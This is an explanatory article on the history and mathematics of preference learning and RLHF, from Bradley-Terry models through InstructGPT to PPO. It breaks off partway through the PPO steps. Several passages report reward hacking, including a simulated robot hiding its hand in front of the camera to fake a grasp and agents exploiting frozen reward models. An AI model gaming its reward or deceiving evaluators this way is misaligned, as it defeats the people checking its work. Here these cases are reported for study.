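# Preference learning before InstructGPT, and the open replications of instruction-tuned language models

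## Background: from predicting text to following instructions

An instruction-tuned language model is a text-generating neural network that developers have trained further to carry out requests in ordinary language. Preference learning is a family of methods for training a system on people's judgments of which output is better, and it is useful where nobody can write down a formula for success. OpenAI used preference learning to train InstructGPT, a group of instruction-tuned models it presented in January 2022, and used nearly the same method for ChatGPT, released later that year. OpenAI's announcement of the InstructGPT models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), called the core technique an existing one and cited research from 2017 onward. Since then, academic groups, non-profit institutes and companies have tried to rebuild InstructGPT in the open, some by following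 the published steps and others by very different methods.

### Predicting the next token

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. During pretraining, developers run the network over a very large body of text, most of it from the web, and adjust its parameters so that the token that really came next receives a higher probability. For a text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training lowers the loss

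$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. To produce text, a program draws one token from the model's distribution, adds it to the end and runs the network again. A model with this training and no other is a pretrained or base model. For a base model an instruction is just more text, and the output is whatever would probably follow it on a page.

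OpenAI illustrated the consequence with the request "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3, the company's base model from 2020, continued with four more requests of the same sort: explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT wrote that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back for everyone to see. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave the reason in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022): GPT-3 guesses at a pattern, as if the line stood on some random web page. On a web page the line could well belong to a list of exercises, and then more exercises are the right prediction. (The article suggests that GPT-3 might explain gravity or the Big Bang instead of the moon landing. In the completion that OpenAI printed, it explains nothing.)

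OpenAI chose that example for its own announcement, so it illustrates the problem without measuring it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook by a researcher who helped build several of the open models, shows the same behavior in a much stronger model. In its example, the largest base model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family receives an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order, a stray search string and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI trained from Llama 3.1, also names Bush, but it responds as if to a question, giving his dates in office and then stopping.

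Users can also get a base model to follow instructions by putting a few example instructions with good answers before their own request, which makes an answer the most likely continuation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, included GPT-3 with such a prefix among its baselines. The prefix improved GPT-3's results, but human judges still preferred the largest InstructGPT model 71 percent of the time. GPT-3 therefore already had some of the ability to follow instructions, and InstructGPT's training made doing so the default.

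### The basic vocabulary, on one prompt

The moon-landing request is a prompt, $x$, and the text the model writes after it is a response, $y$. Researchers call the model in training the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Here the action is a whole response, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives the response $y$ to the prompt $x$. GPT-3 put too much probability on lists of further requests. Post-training, which means all training after pretraining, shifts that probability to other responses.

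Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example responses, using the same kind of loss as pretraining. For example, a person writes a good explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, and training raises the probability of each token in that explanation. Instruction tuning is SFT on many different instructions, in the hope that the model will also follow new ones.

A comparison takes less work from the person, who reads two responses to the moon-landing prompt, perhaps one about astronauts and photographs and one about orbital mechanics, and records which is better. A reward is a single number $r(x, y)$ for how good a response is. People rarely supply such numbers directly, so researchers train a second network, the reward model, on many comparisons until the preferred response tends to get the higher score. They usually relate scores to choices with the Bradley-Terry model,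 a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons.

Reinforcement learning then lets the policy write its own responses. It answers the moon-landing prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. In symbols, the aim is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x, y) \,\big],$$

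where $D$ is a collection of prompts. In practice researchers subtract a KL penalty, a charge for moving too far from the model they started with. This is a reduced form of reinforcement learning. Lambert contrasts it with a thermostat, whose decision to switch on the heater changes the temperature it meets next. A response to the moon-landing prompt changes nothing of the kind: the episode ends with the score, and the next prompt comes from the dataset whatever the model wrote.

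A demonstration of how to explain the moon landing trains the model to reproduce one explanation word for word, even though many others would be just as good. A comparison rates one whole response as worse than another, so the model also learns what to avoid. Lambert offers this difference as an intuition for why training on preferences generalizes to new kinds of request better than imitation does.

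### The InstructGPT recipe

Ouyang and colleagues describe three steps. In step 1, contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, which came partly from the contractors and partly from OpenAI's customers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations. In step 2, contractors ranked several model responses to the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings. In step 3, the team used a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), to train the model from step 1 to score well on the reward model. A developer can repeat steps 2 and 3 with new comparisons of the improved model's responses. Steps 2 and 3 together are commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

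OpenAI said the three steps took less than 2 percent of the compute and data that pretraining takes, and for that reason described the process as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. A group that could never afford to pretrain a large model can therefore still post-train one if somebody else releases the base. Lambert defends a version of the unlocking view but thinks it will probably hold only for light post-training recipes. Post-training's share of compute has since grown. R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took 147,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, about 5 percent of the 2.8 million spent pretraining its base. Reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an Allen Institute model of late 2025, occupied 200 GPUs for four weeks.

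### Three things that people call replication

Scientists use "reproduce" and "replicate" inconsistently, sometimes with opposite meanings. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) records that ACM, a professional society for computing, swapped its definitions of the two words that year to match other sciences. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) set out definitions from six contexts and found them incompatible. It is safer to say what a team did, and for InstructGPT that means three activities.

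The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) reserves "reproducibility" for getting the same results by rerunning a published experiment with its original data and code. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this for InstructGPT, because the company released neither GPT-3's parameters nor the contractors' demonstrations and comparisons.

A team can instead apply the published method to new data, writing or buying its own demonstrations, gathering its own comparisons and carrying out the same three steps. The National Academies call this kind of confirmation "replicability", but Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, sort the cases more finely, by whether the data, the analysis or both changed. A group that starts from another base model, hires other labelers and writes its own PPO code has changed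 both, and they call a result that survives these changes "generalisable". Such a result is strong evidence for the method. A failure is much harder to interpret, because the fault may lie in the data, the base model, the code or a setting the original paper never mentioned.

A paper may not mention every setting used. Pineau and colleagues list under-specified training procedures and missing or faulty code among the common reasons why machine learning results cannot be reproduced. They also cite an attempt to replicate the results of 255 papers, which succeeded in 63.5 percent of cases overall, in 85 percent where the original authors helped, and in 4 percent where the authors did not reply. Pineau and colleagues point out that authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help, so the gap, though very large, may overstate the effect of that help. Even when the code is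 available, copying it also copies its mistakes, and writing the algorithm afresh from the paper's description is one way to find them.

The loosest form of replication matches the resulting behavior by any means available. In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned LLaMA, Meta's base model, on a small set of human-written examples extended with many machine-written ones. Alpaca and Vicuna are the best-known results. They behaved enough like ChatGPT to cause excitement, and Lambert recalls that people judged them mainly by impression and by human ratings. Much of the training text was imitation data, meaning responses taken from another, usually stronger, model. Matching the behavior this way shows that another method can produce it, but doesn't show whether InstructGPT's behavior came from the demonstrations, the comparisons or the reinforcement learning. It also makes the imitator dependent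 on someone else's finished model. Many people nevertheless concluded that instruction tuning was enough and RLHF was unnecessary. Lambert thinks later results refuted this view.

### Open weights, open code, open data, open recipe

The developer's releases determine which of these activities an outsider can attempt. With open weights, anyone can download the trained parameters, run the model and train it further, but they can learn little from the parameters about how the developer produced them. Open code lets others inspect the training program and run it on their own data. With open data, the prompts, demonstrations and comparisons are public, so others can check them for errors or for test questions that have leaked into training. An open recipe is a written account of which data the developer used and in what proportions, how they filtered it, and which training stages they ran, in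 what order and with which settings.

Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) complain in *Rufus-Air* that many base models are now public, but reports on post-training leave out details that another team would need to reproduce the work. Their own project, at Amazon, was only partly open. They started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a model with open weights, used open-source training software and documented eight training stages in order. For supervised fine-tuning, they used about nine million examples from 17 public datasets and commissioned no new human annotation, though many of the responses in those datasets came from other language models. Having the data allowed them to screen it against their tests, and they removed 4,187 examples. But the stage that trains web search relied on an internal search service, and the supervised stage alone ran on 512 GPUs, which other teams may not be able to afford.

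"Fully open" means that the weights, training data, code and recipe are all public. The term can apply to all of a model's training or only to its post-training. Tülu 3's post-training is fully open, but its best-known versions build on Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data Meta has not released. The Allen Institute's Olmo models are open from pretraining onward.

### Timeline

The dates come chiefly from Lambert and from the works that OpenAI and Chang and colleagues cite.

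- 1952: Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry publish their statistical method of paired comparisons.
- 2017: Paul Christiano and colleagues train agents in Atari games and simulated robots from human comparisons.
- 2019: Daniel Ziegler and colleagues bring the approach to language models.
- 2020: Nisan Stiennon and colleagues apply it to summarization.
- 2021: Two teams publish FLAN and T0, which learn from existing language tasks in the form of instructions.
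- January 2022: OpenAI announces InstructGPT.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- Early 2023: Alpaca, Vicuna and other fine-tuned versions of LLaMA appear.
- May 2023: Rafael Rafailov and colleagues post direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.
- Autumn 2024: The Allen Institute for AI publishes Tülu 3.
- Late 2025: The Allen Institute publishes Olmo 3.
- September 2026: The Amazon team publishes Rufus-Air.

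## Learning a reward from human comparisons

The statistical methods behind InstructGPT's reward model are decades older than language models, and researchers working on robots and video games had already combined them with reinforcement learning. In that work, people usually judged a stretch of behavior, such as a second or two of a game, rather than text.

### Why researchers ask for comparisons

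To score hundreds of responses from one to ten, a person has to decide what a seven means and apply that standard consistently, which isn't necessary when comparing two responses. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially when judging simulated robots. The researchers observed this while running the project and gave no figures for it.

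The team also tested two kinds of feedback by replacing the human with a program that knew the true reward. The program supplied either the total reward of each clip or only a comparison of two clips. On the robot tasks, a reward model trained on comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that exact totals were hard to predict. On Atari games, where the team had in effect reduced each reward to its sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

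Comparisons also suit tasks that nobody can demonstrate. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) gives the example of simulated robots with many joints and nonhuman bodies. People find it hard to control such robots or judge their individual movements, but they can say which of two stretches of behavior looks better.

### From choices to a scale

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to place things on a scale using nothing but choices between them. Each item has a true position. Every time a person looks at it, the impression falls somewhat above or below that position, and the person picks the item that makes the higher impression. If the errors are independent and follow normal distributions with the same spread $\sigma$, the probability of choosing A over B is

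$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_A - s_B}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the positions and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Items close together split the vote and items far apart produce near agreement, so a researcher can work back from the split to the distance.

Bradley and Terry, in 1952, gave each item a positive strength and set A's chance of winning equal to A's share of the two strengths. With each strength written as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is a score, the model becomes

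$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \operatorname{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B), \qquad \operatorname{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The curve has nearly the same shape as Thurstone's and is simpler to compute. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo rating system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

A labeler may also rank several responses at once. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices: the labeler picks the best of all $K$ responses, then the best of those left, and so on. If the labeler puts $y_1$ first and $y_K$ last, the probability of that ranking is

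$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x, y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x, y_j)}}.$$

With two responses, this reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula. For three responses with scores of 1.2, 0.2 and −0.8, the probability of ranking them from highest to lowest score is 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49.

### The training loss

A reward model starts without useful scores, and training has to find them. The usual principle is maximum likelihood: choose the parameters under which the recorded choices were most probable. Call the response that the labeler preferred $y_w$ and the one that the labeler rejected $y_l$. Each comparison contributes a factor $\operatorname{sigmoid}(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ to the probability of the data. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns it into a loss to minimize:

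$$L = -\sum \log \operatorname{sigmoid}\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big).$$

Suppose a reward model scores two answers about the moon landing, giving 1.2 to one that describes astronauts and photographs and 0.2 to one that describes orbital mechanics. The difference is 1.0, so the model predicts that a labeler will prefer the first answer 73 percent of the time. The loss is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$ if the labeler prefers the first answer and $-\ln 0.27 = 1.31$ if the labeler prefers the second.

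Training then pushes the two scores apart after the expected choice and together after the surprising one. The strength of each push is the slope of the loss, 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. If 73 of 100 labelers choose the astronauts, the pushes cancel and the gap stays at 1.0. If all 100 choose them, every push widens the gap, and it keeps growing. A reward model therefore needs some regularization to limit extreme scores.

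Because the loss depends only on differences between scores, adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. Scores of 6.2 and 5.2 predict the same 73 percent chance that the first response is preferred as scores of 1.2 and 0.2. With text, labelers compare responses to the same prompt, so the loss would stay the same even if each prompt had its own constant. A score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore doesn't establish that the first response is better. Doubling the scores does change the predictions, since a gap of 2.0 predicts 88 percent.

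### Training agents from human judgments before deep learning

In *TAMER* (2008), Knox and Stone let a person train a program by watching it act and signaling approval or disapproval. The program treated each signal as a number, fitted a model of these signals, and took whichever action it predicted would earn the most approval. It considered only immediate approval, so the trainer had to consider a move's long-term merit. On Tetris, the program cleared more than 50 lines a game by its third game and learned about ten times faster than the best programs without a trainer. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), Knox and Stone told their Tetris trainers to expect about ten minutes of practice and a fifteen-minute session.

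In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) had a robot demonstrate a policy and an expert rank it against earlier ones. The program learned from the rankings to estimate the value of a whole policy, then used the estimate to build the next candidate. The method needed no simulator, and they tested it on one robot in a maze and on two interacting robots. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) had the program actively choose what the expert would rank. Their motivating case was a swarm of robots, for which an expert can hardly write a reward or demonstrate the behavior but can often still rank the attempts.

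Also in 2012, Aaron Wilson and colleagues had a judge choose between two short trajectories (sequences of situations and actions) instead of whole policies. As Christiano and colleagues describe the method, it assumed that the judge preferred the trajectory closer to a target policy the judge had in mind, and it used Bayesian inference to estimate that policy. In the experiments, a program that followed the same assumption made the judgments, so the results didn't show whether the method would work with people. The same year, Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues did without numerical rewards altogether. Their method compared runs that began in the same situation with different actions, and learned from the outcomes how to rank the actions available in each situation.

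### Christiano and colleagues, 2017

All of this work used small problems or hand-designed features. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind took the form of their questions from Wilson and their general approach from Akrour, but replaced the designed features with deep neural networks. They trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games without giving the agents the reward. They also blacked out the Atari score and removed the signal that ends an episode when a robot falls over, since an agent could have learned the goal from either.

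Three processes ran at the same time. The policy acted in the environment and learned from the reward model's predictions by ordinary reinforcement learning. A program cut pairs of clips from the policy's behavior and showed them to a person. The reward model trained on the answers collected so far. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and the person could choose the left one, the right one, a tie or "can't tell". Contractors received a short guide to each task and a general rule to pick the clip "in which better things happen". For Atari tasks, they first played the game for five minutes.

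The network predicted a reward $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ for each step, where $o_t$ is what the agent observed and $a_t$ what it did. The score of a clip was the sum over its steps:

$$P(\text{clip 1} \succ \text{clip 2}) = \operatorname{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) - \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)\Big).$$

People judged whole clips, and fitting the reward to their judgments assigned credit to individual moments within the clips. The team also assumed that a person answers at random 10 percent of the time, which changes the predicted probability from $P$ to $0.9P + 0.05$. This limits the loss on a single choice to at most 3.0, whereas one accidental wrong answer on an obvious pair could otherwise produce an enormous loss.

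The team trained three reward models, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their normalized outputs. To choose which pairs of clips people would compare, the program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and selected those on which the three models' predictions varied most. Comparisons should be more informative where the models disagree. The team called this method a crude approximation and found that on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

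Labeling continued throughout training, at a decreasing rate. On Atari, the first 500 comparisons came from an untrained policy, and the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels so that it kept up with the agent's changing behavior. When the team gathered every label at the start, the results were poor, because the agent maximized a reward learned from early labels that covered only part of what matters in the game. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless identical rallies.

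| Task | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight robot tasks | 700 | Close to reinforcement learning on the true reward |
| Eight robot tasks | 1,400, from a program | Slightly better than the true reward |
| BeamRider, Pong | 3,300, from a program | Equal or close to the true reward |
| Breakout, Space Invaders | Up to 5,500 and beyond | Substantial progress, never equal to the true reward |
| Q*bert | 5,500, from people | Failed to beat the first level |
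| Enduro | 5,500, from people | Better than the same algorithm on the true reward |

In the driving game Enduro, an agent acting at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely earns points. The human labelers favored any progress toward overtaking, which gave the agent something to learn from. On most other games, human labels worked as well as the same number of labels from a program or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 percent fewer program labels. The comparison is rough because the team ran each task only once with human labels but averaged three to five runs with program labels.

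The team also trained behaviors for which no reward existed. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in Enduro learned to stay level with the traffic from about 1,300. The researchers made these comparisons themselves. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated experience, and that a reward function staff spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant backflip.

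People had to judge only a small share of the agent's experience, because the reward model scored every step. The preprint puts this share at less than 1 percent, while the abstract of the conference version puts it at about 0.1 percent. For Atari, the published settings imply roughly 0.5 percent (5,500 pairs of 25-step clips out of 50 million steps). The team estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 for computing and $36 for 5,000 labels at the US minimum wage, and concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring little benefit. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) nevertheless criticized the method for needing thousands of labels and constant human supervision while the policy trains.

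In another failure, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the human judges to be grasping it. OpenAI fixed this case by adding thick lines to the scene to help people judge depth. More labels of the same kind would have made things worse, because people sincerely preferred the clips that showed the false grasp.

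### Starting from demonstrations

An agent that starts by acting at random gives people little to compare. In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game where points are rare, one clip of aimless movement is about as good as another. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, 2018) therefore trained the policy to imitate recordings of an expert player before collecting comparisons. In some experiments, they also automatically labeled each expert clip as better than a clip from the early policy.

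The experiments covered nine games, with up to 6,800 comparisons each, and a program that knew the score supplied most of the comparisons. Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat pure imitation in at least seven games. Comparisons alone had brought no progress on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. On Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels outperformed one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. But the expert played Enduro rather badly, and agents that started from those recordings did worse than agents without them. InstructGPT later also used demonstrations first and comparisons afterward.

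Ibarz and colleagues also changed the reinforcement learning algorithm, from one that adjusts the policy directly to one that estimates the value of each action. The method still worked, but scores on individual games changed considerably. With comparisons alone, the new agent scored 3,000 to 4,000 on BeamRider, where the 2017 agent had reached 10,000. On Enduro, with labels from a program, the new agent scored around 1,500. The 2017 agent had scored nothing with such labels, although it did learn the game from human ones. Ibarz and colleagues also stopped using disagreement to choose questions, because it did no better than random choice and slowed training.

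To test what happens when labeling stops, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although the new agent had a finished reward model from the start, it did not do significantly better in any game. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. Its predicted reward climbed while its real score collapsed, because it had found behavior that the reward model overrated, a problem known as reward hacking. While labeling continues, people see the new behavior and mark it down. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting cases of reward hacking only with frozen reward models.

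### Where the assumptions fail

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response one score, regardless of who is judging. If half of the labelers prefer short answers and the other half prefer long ones, the loss is lowest when short and long answers get equal scores, as it would be if no labeler cared about length. Christiano and colleagues list inconsistency between contractors among the likely reasons why human labels did worse than labels generated by a program.

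The gaps between scores must also add up. If A beats B 73 percent of the time and B beats C 73 percent of the time, each gap is 1.0, so the gap between A and C is 2.0 and the model must predict that A beats C 88 percent of the time. Real judgments need not follow this rule, or even be transitive. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge who compares robots on position, speed and stability and prefers whichever wins on two of the three. If robot A ranks first in position and second in speed, B ranks first in stability and second in position, and C ranks first in speed and second in stability, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

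No three scores can represent that cycle. The best fit gives all the robots the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, even though the judge has a clear preference in each. A group can produce such a cycle by majority vote even when each member's own ranking is consistent, which is Condorcet's paradox. These examples show that cycles are possible, but not how often labelers produce them. Colaço Carr and colleagues avoid the problem by giving up single scores and looking for a policy that no other policy beats on average. They cite four papers in which such methods outperformed reward maximization on tasks with few steps.

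A comparison also doesn't show how much better the winner is. Ibarz and colleagues point out that rewards of 10 and 11 produce the same label as rewards of 10 and 100. The Bradley-Terry model infers the size of a gap from how often people disagree about which option is better, or from chains of comparisons through intermediate cases. In their experiments on Seaquest, a submarine game, the labels failed to convey how much more rescuing a boatload of divers was worth than shooting another enemy.

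Finally, the model treats errors as independent noise, which averages out as labels accumulate. Some errors fit that assumption. Ibarz and colleagues measured mistakes in 5 to 10 percent of their human labels, and simulated errors at those rates did little harm except in Montezuma's Revenge. But their labelers also departed from the score in consistent ways, which more labels from the same people would not have corrected. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not deduct points for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes gained by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart.

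### What more data can guarantee

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out what a large number of comparisons guarantees when the assumptions do hold. They require the true reward to be linear, $r(x,y) = \theta^\star \cdot \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ lists $d$ features of the prompt and response that are known and fixed in advance, and $\theta^\star$ holds their true weights. Labelers must choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. Features and weights must be bounded, and the weights must sum to zero, a convention that makes them identifiable. Under some further regularity conditions, the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ from $n$ comparisons satisfies, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

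$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^\star\|_{\Sigma} \le C \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The left side is the typical error in the predicted score gap, averaged over the pairs that labelers actually compared. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. The constant $C$ grows steeply with the range of possible rewards because labelers almost always agree when rewards lie far apart, and near-unanimous votes give little information about the size of a gap. Zhu and colleagues prove similar bounds for rankings, both for the Plackett-Luce likelihood and for InstructGPT's practice of splitting each ranking into pairs. With large samples, the Plackett-Luce likelihood is more efficient than splitting.

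A reward model that is accurate on the compared pairs can still produce a bad policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four actions in which the policy that always takes the highest-scoring action falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. The bound barely constrains the estimated scores of actions that labelers rarely saw, so one of these can have the highest score by luck. Their remedy, called pessimism, scores each policy by the lowest value consistent with the data, so that rarely compared actions lose their advantage. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ comparisons, provided that the comparisons cover the kind of behavior that the best policy would show.

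InstructGPT doesn't meet the conditions exactly, because training its reward model also changes the features. Zhu and colleagues still see their result as a theoretical reason to keep the policy close to its starting point. Ziegler and colleagues had done this with a KL penalty when they applied reward learning to text in 2019.

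## Training a text generator against a learned reward

Before anyone had a learned reward for text, researchers applied reinforcement learning to it using rewards that a program could compute easily. These rewards often didn't match human readers' judgments.

### Training on BLEU and ROUGE

BLEU measures how many short word sequences a machine translation shares with one written by a person, and ROUGE does much the same for summaries. Researchers designed both to evaluate finished systems without paying people to read the output. From about 2015, several groups also used them as rewards in reinforcement learning.

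Training on a score for the whole output might fix some weaknesses of supervised fine-tuning. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point out that the supervised loss does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from the choice of one synonym over another. It also trains the model to imitate bad demonstrations along with good ones.

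But ROUGE is a rough guide to quality. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a count of shared words can't tell them apart. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with human labelers about 57 percent of the time on pairs of summaries from their supervised models, but only about 50 percent of the time, which is chance, on summaries from their better models. They also generated many summaries per post and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. As the number of candidates grew, quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than when they chose summaries using a learned reward model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues quote Romain Paulus and colleagues, who trained summarizers on ROUGE in 2017 and concluded that the practice "can be detrimental to the model quality".

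### The KL penalty and rewards from people

One remedy was to keep the model close to what it had already learned from human text. Natasha Jaques and colleagues did this for melodies in *Sequence Tutor* (2016), with rewards that included rules of music theory. Because such rules cover only part of what makes a melody good, and a model trained on real melodies has learned much of the rest, they treated the trained model as a prior. They maximized the reward minus a penalty for moving away from that prior, an idea from KL control, a branch of control theory. In 2019 Jaques and colleagues used related methods for dialogue, with rewards based on implicit human preferences.

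The other remedy was to get the reward from people. Khanh Nguyen and colleagues approximated this in 2017 by training a translation system on BLEU scores distorted to resemble human error. In 2018 Julia Kreutzer and colleagues learned a reward for translation from real human evaluations. They trained their system off-policy, meaning that it learned from translations it had not produced itself. In 2019 Florian Böhm and colleagues fitted a reward to human ratings of about 2,500 news summaries and trained a policy on it. People preferred its summaries to those of a policy trained on ROUGE.

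### The objective and its exact solution

Ziegler and colleagues combined both remedies with a pretrained language model. With $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model and $r$ for the learned reward, the aim is to maximize

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big].$$

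The KL divergence is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference model rarely gives. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats, and the coefficient $\beta$ is the penalty per nat.

This problem has an exact solution:

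$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Solving the first equation for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ for each prompt. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

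Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses:

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Best policy at $\beta = 1$ | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Best policy at $\beta = 0.25$ | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.96 |

At $\beta = 1$, the exponential factors are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.70, 0.54 and 0.74, and dividing by the sum, 1.98, gives the third row. This policy reaches an objective of 0.68. Leaving the reference model unchanged would give 0.40. Always choosing C would earn a reward of 2 but incur a penalty of 2.30 nats, for a total of −0.30. At $\beta = 0.25$, the penalty per nat is small enough that nearly all the probability goes to C. That is a good outcome unless the reward model has overrated C.

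A response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability whatever its reward, so the solution only reweights responses the reference model could already produce. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the solution, because the constant cancels in the division by $Z(x)$, so it doesn't matter here that comparisons determine those rewards only up to a constant.

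Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for real text because there are too many possible continuations. GPT-2, the base model that Ziegler and colleagues used, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about $10^{113}$ continuations of 24 tokens. When the divergence from the reference model was small, the team could estimate the best achievable reward by sampling many continuations from that model and reweighting them. After two million training episodes, reinforcement learning still fell well short of that estimate, though longer training largely closed the gap.

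### How PPO trains a language model

PPO approaches the solution by trial and error. John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published it in 2017 as a general reinforcement learning algorithm. When PPO trains a text generator, each token counts as an action, and one round of training has five steps.

1. **Sampling.** The program draws a batch of prompts, and the current policy writes a response to each. The program records the probability that the policy gave to every token.

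2. **Scoring.** The reward model reads each finished response and outputs one number. The program subtracts the KL charge, $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. The logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over its tokens, so the charge can fall on each token separately, while the score arrives only at the last one.

3. **Value estimate.** Another network, the value network, looks at the prompt and the tokens so far and predicts the total reward still to come. Some prompts are easy to answer well, and a high score on one of those says little about the response.

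4. **Advantage.** The advantage is the amount by which things went better than predicted. If the value network expected 0.6 and the response earned 1.0, the advantage is 0.4. To assign credit to individual tokens, the program computes the surprise at each token, $\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at that token and $V_t$ the prediction just before it. The token's advantage is then $A_t = \delta_t + \lambda \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \cdots$. Stiennon and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.95, so surprises further ahead count slightly less.

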